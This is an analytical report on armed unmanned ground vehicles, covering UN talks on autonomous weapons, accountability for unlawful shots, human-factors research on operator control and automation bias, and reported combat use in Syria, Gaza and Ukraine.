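The convention's review conference, which began in Geneva on 16 November, made the next decision. It ended early on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Instead, the experts have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said that a binding agreement was still possible. The ICRC called the outcome a missed opportunity.

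About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which cites Reuters. The convention works by consensus, so one objection can block a proposal most members support. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had formally proposed treaty negotiations. Ukraine, which is using unmanned weapons in its war, was among the countries that supported or were open to a new protocol, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026).

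Counts of support for a treaty vary because they measure different things. Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations in September, 70 of them among the convention's 128 parties. The ICRC cites a figure of 163 states, which comes from an October resolution in a UN General Assembly committee. That resolution called for negotiations on "an instrument", so a state could vote for it and still want the result to be voluntary.

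Supporters of a treaty argue that existing law is too general. Austria's delegate warned in September that many separate national interpretations could undermine that law. At the same meeting, Russia's delegate said the law already applies in full, that autonomous weapons could reduce harm, and that each state should decide how to keep control. The United States wanted more work on how existing rules apply and, before the November conference, proposed taking five years to draft non-binding guidelines. India asked for enough time and warned against stigmatising new technology. In its September statement, China supported developing rules by consensus but did not commit to a binding treaty.

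Russia is right that existing law already applies to UGVs, since shooting a soldier who has clearly surrendered is unlawful. But the general rules don't limit how long a gun may run unsupervised or how large an area it may cover, and an operator needs such limits before a mission. An army can write them into its own orders without waiting for the UN talks in Geneva. That would be sensible, because the talks run until 2028 and the US Army intends to be fielding autonomous combat vehicles by then.

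The talks could also move outside the convention. Countries frustrated with slow progress on landmines negotiated the Ottawa Treaty outside the UN process, and the United States never joined. A treaty on autonomous weapons negotiated this way could be stricter, but it would probably lack some of the countries most likely to build armed UGVs.

### Who answers for an unlawful shot

Suppose the UGV in the trench kills the surrendering soldier. Critics of autonomous weapons argue that there may be nobody to hold responsible, which they call a responsibility or accountability gap. Human Rights Watch's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2024) describes significant obstacles to holding individuals accountable under criminal and civil law. A court can't punish the machine. The programmer may have written the code years earlier for a different battlefield,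 and the operator may never have seen the soldier. The commander may not have intended or expected the death, and war crimes generally require a guilty state of mind.

The usual reply is that the commander who orders the weapon's use is responsible. The ICRC insists that a person always makes the decision to launch an attack, even if the software later picks the target. The December draft likewise stated that people can't transfer responsibility to machines, and it would have required states to use these weapons within a responsible chain of command.

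This reply works well when the commander knew about the danger. Someone who sends a gun into an occupied trench after reading that it can't recognise surrender has made a decision that a court can judge. The reply works less well if the tests were good, the commander respected every limit and the software failed in a way nobody had foreseen. The commander may then be responsible for explaining the decision and compensating for the loss, without being guilty of a crime.

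Ordinary weapons can also kill civilians without anyone having committed a crime, as when a shell has a hidden defect, though the state may still owe compensation. Autonomy makes such cases harder to resolve because more people contribute to each shot and investigators may not be able to reconstruct why the software fired. Harder tasks also leave more room for failures that nobody foresaw. A court has a clearer standard for judging the commander when the mission is short, the area has been checked and there is only one type of target.

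Naming the operator as responsible can also hide the gap by making the operator a "moral crumple zone". The records would show a human decision even if the operator had only half a second to stop the gun, or approved the shot based on a cropped picture that left out the raised hands.

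## Testing whether the operator can really exercise control

An army can require a person to approve every shot and still leave that person very little control. To refuse a bad shot, the operator needs a clear enough picture of the target, time to judge it, attention to spare, a working link to the vehicle and the power to stop the gun. It makes sense to check these in order, because more time won't help an operator whose camera doesn't show a bystander, and a stop button won't help one who is busy with another vehicle. Legal tests of control require much the same things, but only trials can show whether operators have them.

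### A clear enough picture

Teleoperation leaves a person the least attention for looking around, even though it might seem to give them the most control. In *Human-Robot Interaction in the Context of Simulated Route Reconnaissance Missions*, Chen, Durlach and colleagues (2008) had people search a route with a semi-autonomous UGV, a semi-autonomous drone, a teleoperated UGV, or all three together. People found the fewest targets when they had only the teleoperated vehicle, probably because driving it took so much effort. With all three vehicles, they found no more targets than with the semi-autonomous UGV or the drone alone, and they were less likely to finish in time.

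Slower video and a quarter-second control delay did not significantly affect how many targets people found. This is mildly reassuring about scouting, but spotting an object beside a road is a different task from noticing that a man has just raised his hands.

*An Overview of Humans and Autonomy for Military Environments* (Barnes, Chen and colleagues, 2013) describes a study at the University of Central Florida that divided the operator's work into smaller steps. Participants operated small robots in a 1/35-scale model of an Iraqi city. They had to detect a possibly important object and stop the robot, identify the object, and choose the response that the rules of engagement called for.

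| Arrangement | Detect and stop | Identify | Choose response | Accuracy at detecting and stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Person | Person | Person | 37% |
| Collaborative | Software | Person | Software | 58% |
| Autonomous | Software | Software, person can override | Software, person can override | 67% |

Operators working manually missed most of what they should have stopped for. Software did the detecting in the other two arrangements, so the gap between 58% and 67% is hard to attribute to the operator. The collaborative arrangement was best for identifying objects and choosing responses, except when the operator's workload was high.

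The software was also better than people at choosing the response, and people could make the outcome worse by overriding it. But the researchers had written the rules of engagement themselves, so every object had a correct response that someone could program. The result supports letting software make choices for which people have fully specified the rules. It has little bearing on judgements such as how much force is necessary.

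Better equipment can improve operators' awareness of their surroundings. In field experiments at Fort Benning, which Barnes and colleagues also review, soldiers identified targets better and faster when a head-controlled camera was combined with three-dimensional sound, although the equipment was too bulky for infantry. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026) reports that touch cues, with or without visual ones, raised awareness among people supervising ground and air vehicles without adding to their workload. But participants rated their own awareness, and a person can feel well informed while missing something. A tester could instead put a child behind a parked car and ask operators afterwards who was in the street.

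### Enough time to judge

Operators take several seconds to answer even simple questions about the vehicle they are controlling. In September 2008, 13 soldiers at Fort Bliss, Texas, sat in the back of a moving armoured vehicle and operated an unmanned one over 3.3 kilometres of desert track. Alban, Cosenzo and colleagues report in *Robotics Collaboration Army Technology Objective Capstone Soldier Experiment* that researchers asked the soldiers a question over headphones about once a minute. The easiest questions, such as which way the vehicle was heading, took seven to nine seconds on average, and soldiers got 76% to 83% of them right. Questions about what would happen next, such as how long until the vehicle reached a certain area, took nine to 13 seconds, with 68% to 79% right.

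It is harder to judge whether a person in a doorway is a fighter than to tell which way the vehicle is pointing. A procedure that gives an operator three seconds to make that judgment would need strong evidence that people can make it in that time.

The Fort Bliss trial also measured the delay when a soldier takes over from self-driving software. At certain points soldiers had to leave the planned route and read a sign. The vehicle stood still for three seconds on average when they had been steering all along, and for 27 seconds when they had to take over from the software. The software was primitive by current standards, but a soldier who takes over still has to work out where the vehicle is and what is around it. Any plan to let a UGV act alone until the task gets hard has to allow for this delay, which may be too long under fire.

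Missions took longer with the self-driving software, at 24 or 25 minutes compared with about 17 by remote control. All 13 soldiers would still use the software in the field because it freed them to look for bombs and do other work. They preferred remote control, rating it nine out of ten and the software seven, but doubted that they could do anything else while driving that way.

### How many vehicles one person can supervise

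Armies want one soldier to run several vehicles, which divides the soldier's attention. Researchers estimate the limit with a measure called fan-out, which *FleetScape* (2026), a paper on supervising groups of drones, describes as still in use:

fan-out = (time a vehicle can run alone ÷ time each intervention takes) + 1

On an open track, a UGV might run alone for 60 seconds and then need 20 seconds of help. While it runs alone, the operator can help three others for 20 seconds each, so the fan-out is 60/20 + 1 = 4. In a village, the same vehicle might run alone for only 15 seconds and then need 30 seconds of help. The fan-out drops to 15/30 + 1 = 1.5, so one operator can manage one vehicle but not two.

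An operator who can control four vehicles at the start of a mission may be overloaded when conditions change. On the open track, each vehicle needs 20 seconds of attention in every 80, or 25% of the operator's time, so four vehicles keep the operator fully occupied. A vehicle in the village needs 30 seconds in every 45, or 67%. If one of the four enters the village, the total rises to 142%, and the operator must neglect two of the vehicles still on the track to keep up. If all four enter, the total rises to 267%, the full attention of nearly three people. An army that staffs for the open track will therefore be short of operators in the village, where people may have to decide whether to fire.

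Fan-out is also an upper limit, because it assumes the vehicles need help one at a time. If each of the four needs help for a random quarter of the time, whenever one does, there is a 58% chance that at least one of the others does too (1 − 0.75³). An ambush would make them all need help at once. The operator also has to remember what each vehicle was doing. If that adds ten seconds to every intervention, the fan-out on the open track falls from 4 to 3.

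Measured fan-out values are low. *Plan or not* (2014) gives a fan-out of 2.30 for search-and-rescue robots that could plan for themselves and 1.66 for robots that couldn't. At Fort Bliss, soldiers still had to drive 53% of the time when they shared the driving with the software, which implies a fan-out of about 1.9. The course contained traffic cones too short for the vehicle's sensors to detect, so a vehicle with better sensors would have a higher fan-out on the same course.

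Experiments show the strain on operators when several requests or events coincide. In *Introducing ROADS* (2025), remote operators helped automated vehicles get past road works. Waiting times were shortest when operators had one request to handle and longest when they had four, and with four the differences between operators were large. *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021) reports that people monitoring several drones rated their workload at a median of 66 to 72.5 in the calmer scenarios, and 84.5 to 86 when several events coincided and at least one drone failed to respond correctly.

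Military trials have had mixed results:

- In July 2024 the US Army expected soldiers in two control vehicles to run four robotic combat vehicles, but the unit needed a third, according to Breaking Defense's *More soldiers, control vehicles may be required* (2024). With the planned five soldiers in each control vehicle, that would be 15 people for four robots.
- In June 2025 Britain announced that one operator on Salisbury Plain had controlled two UGVs and a drone, all with software to recognise targets. The announcement, carried in ASDNews' *Successful Trial Paves the Way for Improved Reconnaissance on Army Operations* (2025), gives no figures for missed targets or response times.
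- In April 2026 an American brigade tried having one soldier fly three drones, which its commander, Colonel Ryan Bell, said "didn't work that well". Breaking Defense's *How one US Army brigade is learning to sacrifice robots* (2026) adds that a company from the brigade later flew three to five with fewer problems. Bell wants one operator to control as many as 30.

Better software could make Bell's goal realistic for flying to a place and looking at it, but it wouldn't shorten the time a person needs to judge a target. If 30 vehicles each sent one request for permission to fire every ten minutes, the operator would have 20 seconds for each request, provided the requests were evenly spaced and the operator did nothing else. A soldier trying to surrender can't wait a minute for the operator's attention, as a stuck supply vehicle can. The number of armed vehicles per operator should therefore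 depend on how long the most urgent decision can wait.

### Agreeing with the machine

An operator with a clear picture of the situation and plenty of time may still approve whatever the software proposes. Researchers have measured very different amounts of this tendency, called automation bias, which seems to vary with how easily people can check the machine's answer.

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), 135 people played the part of a drone operator. They saw eight images in about five seconds, each marked as containing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and participants had to say how it had been marked. A humanoid robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. When it disagreed, they reversed their answer 58% of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72% to 54%, close to the 50%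 expected from guessing.

Participants felt about 16% more confident when the robot agreed with them, even though it had warned them that it could make mistakes and neither its agreement nor its disagreement was useful evidence. An operator may therefore feel surer after seeing the software's verdict without having learned anything.

Military cadets with an easier task did much better. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) asked 236 West Point cadets to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail. Cadets had seven or ten seconds to look before seeing advice from an AI or a human analyst. In the easier rounds, they switched to a wrong answer from the AI in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for young, university-educated members of the public. Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right. In trials where its advice was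 wrong, the estimated rates were about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public.

Cadets in the easier rounds could compare the aircraft with a guide, whereas Holbrook's participants could no longer see the mark they were trying to remember. The people and tasks differed in other ways too, so the comparison is only suggestive. But if people defer more when they can't check, human approval will offer the least protection when the target is hardest to identify, which is when soldiers and the public most want a person to decide.

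Skill at the task seems to help. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) reports an earlier version of Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, run with the public in nine countries. People who did better in the practice rounds were less likely to change their answers afterwards. An army might therefore gain more by teaching operators to recognise targets without the software than by warning them about AI.

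Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more of these errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. An operator who has seen 500 correct identifications has little reason to check the next one carefully.

Rejecting a system's correct advice can be as deadly as accepting its errors. In 1988 the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner after its crew, according to Kahn and colleagues, rejected the combat system's correct identification of it as civilian. They also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44% of trials, but this probably overstates the cadets' distrust. The cadets' total of 516 trials is about the number of easier rounds with AI advice that the design would produce, so it seems to include rounds in which the cadet already had the right answer and had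 nothing to change.

Advice also affects moral judgements, though perhaps no more when it comes from a machine. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 American cadets worked with a robot or human adviser for three months, then chose how many soldiers and civilians to sacrifice in an imaginary war. After the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, 30 cadets (48%) changed their choice, at almost the same rate for robot and human advisers. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 changed again. The study had no group without advice, so some cadets might have changed their choice anyway. Still, an operator who sees only the software's case for firing could easily reach a different decision from one who also sees the case against.

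### One button on the Bullfrog

In July 2026 the US Marine Corps chose Bullfrog, a robotic gun station, to shoot down drones. It will be part of a counter-drone system mounted on two vehicles, according to Military Times' *US Marine Corps turns to AI powered Bullfrog as drone threats expand* (2026). Bullfrog isn't a UGV, but its maker, Allen Control Systems, designed it to fit existing platforms, so an army could mount one on a UGV.

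The Marines' version is a machine gun with software that finds, identifies and tracks a target, then presents it to an operator for approval. TechSpot objects that this reduces human oversight to a single decision, which the operator may have to make under pressure and largely from the AI's output. Bullfrog's maker markets the gun as a defence against drones, but the company's own footage shows it switching from targets in the air to targets on the ground.

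In a statement to The Register, quoted by TechSpot, the company replied that Bullfrog can identify and target people but can't engage them without human oversight. It said the system has "robust software protections against the fully autonomous engagement of designated targets, including human combatants" and is designed to comply with rules of engagement and the laws of war.

This addresses the concern that the gun could decide to kill someone by itself, but not the concern that the person approving the shot may have too little information. The term "human oversight" is also vague. TechSpot describes an operator who approves each shot, which would put a person in the loop. Janes, a defence publisher, calls the system fully autonomous with a human on the loop, and Allen Control Systems markets it as an "autonomous weapon system". These descriptions may refer to different settings. A buyer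 would need to know which settings exist and who can change the software that prevents the gun from firing by itself.

Whether one button is enough depends on the target. Bullfrog's effective range is 800 metres, which a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers in about 29 seconds, long enough for the operator to recognise it. If ten drones arrive together, the operator has less than three seconds for each and approves by reflex. This may be acceptable if no friendly drones or crewed aircraft are nearby. When the gun points at a person on the ground, the operator must also decide whether that person is a fighter, whether they are surrendering and who is behind them. An army could sensibly allow the single button for drones and require a second camera view and a spoken confirmation for people.

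### When the link fails

Every approval so far has relied on a radio or cable link, which an enemy can cut. Both sides in Ukraine routinely do this by jamming. Designers have to decide in advance what the vehicle will do if it loses the link, with separate instructions for the driving and the gun.

| Behaviour without a link | Where it makes sense | What can go wrong | Who controls the gun |
|---|---|---|---|
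| Stop, gun locked | A street with civilians | The enemy captures the vehicle, or it blocks the road | Nobody, it can't fire |
| Return by a known route, gun locked | Scouting | It leads the enemy back to the unit | Nobody, it can't fire |
| Continue, gun locked | Carrying ammunition | It drives into a situation no person has seen | Nobody, it can't fire |
| Continue, fire only on a target already approved | A tank in an empty valley | The crew surrenders, or civilians arrive | A person, but on old information |
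| Defend itself | Open ground under drone attack | The software mistakes something harmless for an attack | The software |

The last row can decide how autonomous the weapon really is. A UGV might watch a road for ten hours, need a soldier's approval for every shot while the link works, and defend itself without approval when the link fails. If the link is down for two hours, a person is in the loop for 80% of the mission. But an enemy who plans to attack will jam the link first, which makes the gun autonomous at a time the enemy chooses. Most of the shooting is therefore likely to happen without a soldier's approval.

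Locking the gun avoids this but lets the enemy easily disarm the vehicle by cutting the link. A commander might therefore want a compromise, such as allowing the cut-off vehicle to shoot at drones but never at people or crewed vehicles. The software would then have to tell these targets apart without an operator's help, and testers should measure how well it does so with the link switched off.

Partial failures are harder to handle than complete ones. The video may freeze while the command link still works, leading an operator to approve a shot based on a picture ten seconds old. The vehicle should reject any approval based on an image older than a set limit, and the screen should show the image's age. Approvals should also expire. If an operator approves a shot at a gunman who then ducks behind a wall, and the link drops, the vehicle shouldn't fire at whoever appears there half a minute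 later.

### The power to stop

People don't always make better decisions when a robot needs their approval than when they can only veto its plan, even though requiring approval seems to give them more power. In the University of Central Florida's second experiment, a simulated robot met pedestrians, and its software chose a response that was right either 60% or 90% of the time. Under "management by consent", the robot stopped and waited for the operator to accept or change its plan. Under "management by exception", it carried out the plan unless the operator overrode it. A third group of trials had no human involvement.

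Operators with the veto made significantly better decisions overall than those who had to approve everything, and better than the software alone. They corrected many of the unreliable software's mistakes and mostly did not interfere with the reliable software. Operators who had to approve everything tended to second-guess the software when it was right. They also trusted that arrangement more than full autonomy, though their results were worse.

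The experiment is good evidence against assuming that more approvals mean better judgement, but it doesn't justify letting a gun fire unless the operator vetoes the shot. The experimenters scored whether the robot followed the right rule near pedestrians. With a gun, wrongly refusing a shot usually does less harm than wrongly allowing one, at least when no soldiers are in immediate danger, and an operator who looks away can't veto a bad shot. The experiment better supports using a veto for driving, so that the operator can focus on decisions about shooting.

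A stop command also has to work fast enough. The Marines' version of Bullfrog can fire 850 rounds a minute, or about 14 a second, so it would fire about 28 more rounds if an operator needed two seconds to stop it. Limiting each approval to a short burst would be more reliable than expecting operators to react faster.

Control depends as much on the operator's standing in the unit as on the equipment. A private who has to justify every refusal to an officer, but no approvals, will learn to approve. Kahn and colleagues note that standing procedures could also require soldiers to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. The commanders who wrote the procedures would then be at fault, and training the operator would not fix the problem.

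### Signs that control is only nominal

An inspector who suspects that a person's approval is a formality could look for these signs:

- The operator sees only the image that the software selected, with no way to look around.
- Operators approve shots faster than they could recognise the same kind of target in training.
- Nobody has calculated how many vehicles one person can supervise in the hardest part of the mission.
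- The gun may do things without a link that it may not do with one.
- Refusing a shot takes more steps or more explanation than approving it.
- Nobody has timed the stop command from the operator's decision to the last round.
- The army claims that people have control but has measured only the machine.

Even careful work can claim human control without reporting how well the operator performed. *Human-Agent Teaming Between Soldiers and Unmanned Ground Systems in a Resupply Scenario* (De Cubber, Le Flécher and colleagues, 2023) describes a Belgian trial with eight UGVs and one control vehicle, in which the mission planner had "meaningful human control" over all aspects of the robots' operations at all times. The paper reports that the robots met every technical requirement, but it gives no measurements of the planner's workload, reaction times or mistakes. That may not matter much for a resupply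 exercise, but an armed version would need those measurements before anyone could accept the claim of control.

A high approval rate doesn't show whether operators are checking the software's targets, because they should approve nearly everything if the software is nearly always right. To find out, an army can plant wrong targets among the real ones during exercises and count how many the operators reject. The test needs many planted errors, because an operator who catches all of 20 could still be missing up to 14% of such errors in the long run, at a 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 5% takes about 60 planted errors without a miss. The errors should also come late in a long shift, when several vehicles need help, since a rested operator with one vehicle will probably catch more of them.

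## Comparing stated limits with how armed ground robots are used in war

Observers can count an operator's mistakes during an exercise, but most of what outsiders learn about armed UGVs in war comes from the units that use them, the companies that sell them and the enemies who claim to have destroyed them, all of whom choose what to release. Their reports still show fairly clearly that armies now send armed UGVs on difficult and lethal missions, well beyond the supply runs that practitioners favoured when researchers asked them. Wherever the reports make clear how the weapon is controlled, a person decides when it fires.

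| Case | Task | Control | Reported result | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syria, 2018 (Uran-9) | Fire support | Remote | Lost links, weak sensors, gun faults | Fair: a Russian military researcher's account |
| Gaza | Probably security and scouting | Unclear | Unknown | Very weak |
| Lyptsi, December 2024 | Assault on Russian positions | Remote | Success | Weak: the brigade's own claim |
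| Kharkiv region, July 2025 | Assault with exploding UGVs | Remote | Surrender, position taken | Fair: video, but from the brigade |
| A 45-day defence | Holding positions with a machine gun | Remote, software helps find targets | Positions held, UGV never hit | Weak to fair: the unit commander's account |
| Near Dobropillya, 2026 | Attack on a five-man squad | Remote | Squad killed | Fair: press report, few details |
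| Operation Vivaldi, 2026 | Breaching, supply, fire support, attack | Mostly remote | Ground retaken by the whole force | Good on UGVs taking part, weak on their share of the success |
| Near Lyman, October 2026 | Attack by 28 UGVs | Remote | Apparently repelled | Weak to fair: Russian footage, no Ukrainian confirmation |
| Kenya exercise | Scouting for a targeting network | Not described | Faster targeting | Weak: the manufacturer's account |

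### Syria and Gaza

Russia tested the Uran-9, a tracked UGV with a 30 mm cannon and anti-tank missiles, in Syria. In 2018 a researcher from a Russian defence ministry institute described the results at a conference, and the defence press reported them. Among buildings, operators could control the vehicle from only 300 to 500 metres away. They lost contact with it 17 times for up to a minute, and twice for up to an hour and a half. Its sensors had a much shorter range than planned, its cannon sometimes fired late, and the vehicle couldn't shoot accurately while moving.

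This account is more believable than most because a military institute has little reason to exaggerate the faults of its own country's weapon. A person was controlling the Uran-9, so none of these failures involved software choosing the wrong target. They involved lost contact, poor vision and inaccurate fire, which respondents in the public surveys rarely had to consider.

Böhm and colleagues compare the use of UGVs in Syria, Gaza and Ukraine. From Syria, they conclude that UGVs are much better suited to jobs that allow a slow pace and careful preparation, such as clearing mines, than to jobs that need quick decisions in contact with the enemy. This distinction is based on how complex the task is, not on whether people approve of killing. However, they rate the Syrian evidence as only medium to limited, and much of their support for the contrast comes from experiments done elsewhere.

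Böhm and colleagues rate the evidence for Gaza as low. Public sources don't establish how many UGVs took part, how often or with what effect. *Possibility of Supporting the Activity of Infantry Units* (Hrdinka, Nohel and colleagues, 2025) cites a press article about Israel sending robots with machine guns to the Gaza border, but that deployment doesn't show how the robots performed in combat. Böhm and colleagues therefore use Gaza as a "stress model", a place where short distances, rubble, tunnels and poor radio reception would make a UGV's job harder. The Gaza case can't show whether anyone kept to a limit on autonomy.

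### What most Ukrainian ground robots do

Ukraine provides far more evidence. Its UGVs completed 31,398 missions in October 2026, about 1,000 a day, up from 7,511 in January, according to Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026). *Defence Forces complete over 100,000 missions using ground drones* (2026) reports that the monthly total rose every month from January to July, when it reached 19,969.

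Nearly all of this is work that soldiers and the public say they accept. Infobae's *Los drones terrestres ucranianos cumplieron en octubre 31.398 misiones en la guerra* (2026) quotes the defence ministry describing all 31,398 October missions as logistics and evacuation. Combat missions therefore seem to fall outside the count, so it is not a measure of robot combat. The ministry's announcement doesn't separate supply missions from evacuations of wounded soldiers.

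The best indication of the size of the armed fleet is a forecast by the Ukrainian manufacturer Tencore, reported by DroneXL (2026). Tencore expected demand for about 40,000 UGVs in 2026, with 10–15% of them armed, or 4,000 to 6,000 vehicles. By late August the ministry had signed contracts for more than 22,000 UGVs of all kinds. If the same share were armed, 2,200 to 3,300 of those would carry weapons. President Volodymyr Zelensky's target for the year is 50,000 UGVs, according to Charter97 (2026).

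Supply runs are simple by the standards of the ALFUS framework, but they are among the most dangerous jobs at the front. Drones have made it deadly to move within 20 to 25 kilometres of the line of contact. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, reports that units lost so many vehicles on supply and evacuation trips that they ran short of pickup trucks. UGVs now carry up to 90% of supplies in some brigades, according to Transatlantic Dialogue Center's *Ukraine's 'Future Force' Interview Series* (2026). The interview is with Igor Shmyrov, who heads the UGV division of Brave1, the government's defence technology platform.

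The mission figures leave out failures. Units earn points for each successful mission they log and can spend them on equipment, so they have a reason to record every success. An army deciding whether to copy Ukraine would also need to know how many vehicles never arrived.

Counts of destroyed vehicles are even less reliable. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*, points out that the Ukrainian General Staff's separate tally since 2022 was only 3,213. Both figures are Ukrainian, and a one-year total can't exceed the five-year total that includes it. On the Russian side, TASS's *Battlegroup North eliminates over 60 Ukrainian ground robotic systems near Kharkov* relays a commander's claim that one division destroyed more than 60 Ukrainian UGVs in November 2026, mostly while they were carrying supplies.

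Ground robots are still a small part of unmanned warfare in Ukraine. In December 2025, Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces flew more than 339,000 drone missions and carried out 2,100 missions with ground vehicles, according to Kyiv Post's *Syrsky*. That is about one ground mission for every 160 flights, although other Ukrainian units also use UGVs.

### Attacking and holding ground

On 20 December 2024 a spokesman for Ukraine's Khartiia Brigade said that the brigade had attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, without infantry, but didn't say when. Kyiv Independent's *For first time, Ukraine attacks Russian positions using solely ground, FPV drones* reports that dozens of unmanned machines took part, including small attack drones that pilots steer by onboard camera (FPV drones) and UGVs with machine guns. Ryan (2026), a retired Australian general, adds that the UGVs watched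 the area and cleared mines, and that they needed human operators. Attacking a defended village is close to the top of any scale of mission complexity, but people did the difficult thinking in this attack.

In March 2024, Russian forces near Avdiivka used armed UGVs to support attacking troops, according to the Ukrainian magazine Focus (2026). The tracked vehicles carried automatic grenade launchers. Focus found no confirmed case of Russia attacking with dozens of armed UGVs at once.

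Armed UGVs are better suited to defence because they can stay in one place. The best-known example is the Droid TW 12.7, a tracked vehicle with a heavy machine gun, which a Ukrainian company called NC13 used to hold off Russian troops for 45 days. LBC's *Ukraine deploys robotic machine gunner that held back Russian troops for weeks* reports that the vehicle worked from several positions and went back every two days for ammunition and maintenance, to a team more than two miles behind the front. At its top speed of about four miles an hour, each trip would have taken at least half an hour each way. Somebody or something else had to cover for it during about 22 of these absences, so it did not defend a position alone, as headlines suggested.

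NC13's commander, Mykola Zinkevych, said that the Russians never realized they were facing a UGV and never hit it. He would know whether his vehicle had been hit, but he could only infer what the enemy believed. Bad weather had also obscured the view of many aerial drones, which helped make the UGV useful and probably made it harder to find.

### Surrendering to a robot

In July 2025 the 3rd Assault Brigade, to which NC13 belongs, announced that Russian soldiers had surrendered to its ground robots in the Kharkiv region. tportal's *Roboti ubojice dolaze*, which relays a New York Times report, describes the attack. Several remote-controlled carts approached, each carrying about 30 kilograms of explosives. An aerial drone dropped a bomb to clear the way. One cart drove ahead and blew up, while the others stopped at a distance to observe. The men in the trench held up a piece of cardboard with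 a message that they wanted to surrender, and two soldiers walked out.

The brigade said that aerial drones escorted the prisoners to Ukrainian lines and that the same positions had withstood two earlier assaults by neighbouring units (Hubina, 2025, *Ground robots of Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade force Russian troops to surrender*).

The soldiers survived because someone read the sign and held the remaining carts back. Software trained to recognise raised hands or a white flag could easily have missed a handwritten message on cardboard, so the episode is a good example of what a person in the loop adds. Some writers nonetheless credit the attack to autonomous machines. Sass, in *The age of robotic warfare has arrived*, calls it a "historic fully autonomous operation", even though people controlled the vehicles throughout.

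A single attack has also been easy to count twice. In April 2026 Zelensky hailed the first capture of an enemy position by unmanned systems alone. According to The Star's *The killer robots are coming* (2026), the attack he presented as proof had been filmed the previous summer.

A second surrender involved a robot with a machine gun. In footage released in January 2026, three soldiers in snow camouflage come out with their hands up and crouch as orders come from a loudspeaker. DawatMedia24's *What Do Ukraine's Robot Soldiers Mean for the Future of Warfare?* says that the robot used AI but doesn't explain what for. The video came from DevDroid, a Ukrainian defence company whose name is also on the TW 12.7. Neither DevDroid nor a brigade would be likely to publish a video of a robot shooting someone who was trying to surrender, so these two cases can't show how often operators notice a surrender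 in time.

### The operations of 2026

By 2026 NC13 was running attacks from underground rooms tens of kilometres behind the front. CNN Portugal's *Os robôs estão a redefinir a guerra na Ucrânia* (2026) describes one in which six exploding UGVs went after three targets. Two blew up first to distract the Russians while the other four tried to get past them. Operators watched through the feeds of drones overhead. When the first vehicle got caught on scrap aluminium, its operator worked it free.

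The unit calculated that its 164 robot attacks would otherwise have taken 2,300 soldiers, about 14 per attack, and that half of them would have been killed or wounded. The resulting estimate of more than 1,000 casualties avoided is probably too high, because a commander who expected to lose half the attackers would have called off many of those attacks. The robots therefore replaced soldiers in some attacks and made other attacks possible. An army considering armed UGVs should count both effects, because more attacks also mean more decisions about whom to kill.

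Noone (2026), in *These terrifying robots could be the future of war*, describes how operators used two machine-gun UGVs and three aerial drones to kill a five-man Russian squad that had slipped behind Ukrainian lines near Dobropillya. Antena 3's *Imagini în premieră* describes a similar attack by Ukraine's 33rd Assault Regiment, but mentions the Orikhiv area, well to the south-west. Russian soldiers reported over the radio that a machine gun was firing at them, without realising it was on a robot. An aerial drone hit one who ran for a building. The two articles may describe different fights, or the same one with a mistaken location.

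The largest test was Operation Vivaldi, a Ukrainian counter-offensive around Lyman that the army revealed in September. The corps commander, Andriy Biletsky, said the operation had retaken 277 square kilometres by mid-October. UGVs cleared mines, breached obstacles, carried supplies, evacuated wounded soldiers and fired grenade launchers. Heavy drones also flew some UGVs over the front and set them down behind Russian positions. But infantry took part throughout, and Ryan stresses that the UGVs were integrated with other forces and did not replace them. Nobody has published a way to work out how much of the territorial gain resulted from using UGVs.

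About two weeks after Vivaldi ended, 28 UGVs reportedly attacked near Lyman without infantry. According to a Russian channel cited in Defence24's *28 robots for an assault?* (2026), 18 carried two anti-tank grenade launchers each, two had automatic grenade launchers, and eight carried explosives to detonate. Russian forces said they spotted the vehicles and destroyed them with aerial drones. As of 6 November, the Ukrainian command had not confirmed the attack.

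David Axe (2026), a defence journalist, nevertheless treats it as the largest confirmed robot attack of the war and concludes that it apparently failed. The Russian video doesn't show whether any UGV got close enough to fight. If the Russian account is right, the attack failed because slow vehicles crossed open ground in daylight under enemy drones. Letting the software choose its own targets would not have solved that problem.

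### How much the software decides

The TW 12.7 illustrates what an armed UGV's software does at the front. According to BGR's *Ukrainian Troops Are Getting Tons Of War Robots* (2026), an operator controls the vehicle from a tablet. One software mode flags any movement in view, and another looks for enemy soldiers, whom it can detect more than 2,000 feet away. A ballistic computer helps with aiming. LBC adds that AI helps the vehicle cross rough ground. In an attack, software does much of the finding and tracking and some of the driving, while the operator decides whether to shoot.

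In a BBC interview reported in Adevărul's *„Războaiele robotizate sunt deja o realitate”. Cum folosesc ucrainenii roboții pe teren*, a Ukrainian officer known as Afghan described the same division of work for modern UGVs in general. He said they can move, observe and detect the enemy by themselves, but an operator decides whether to open fire. Shmyrov described a goal he called "Level 4" automation, in which software handles most processes but a person always makes the final decision to move, fire or detonate.

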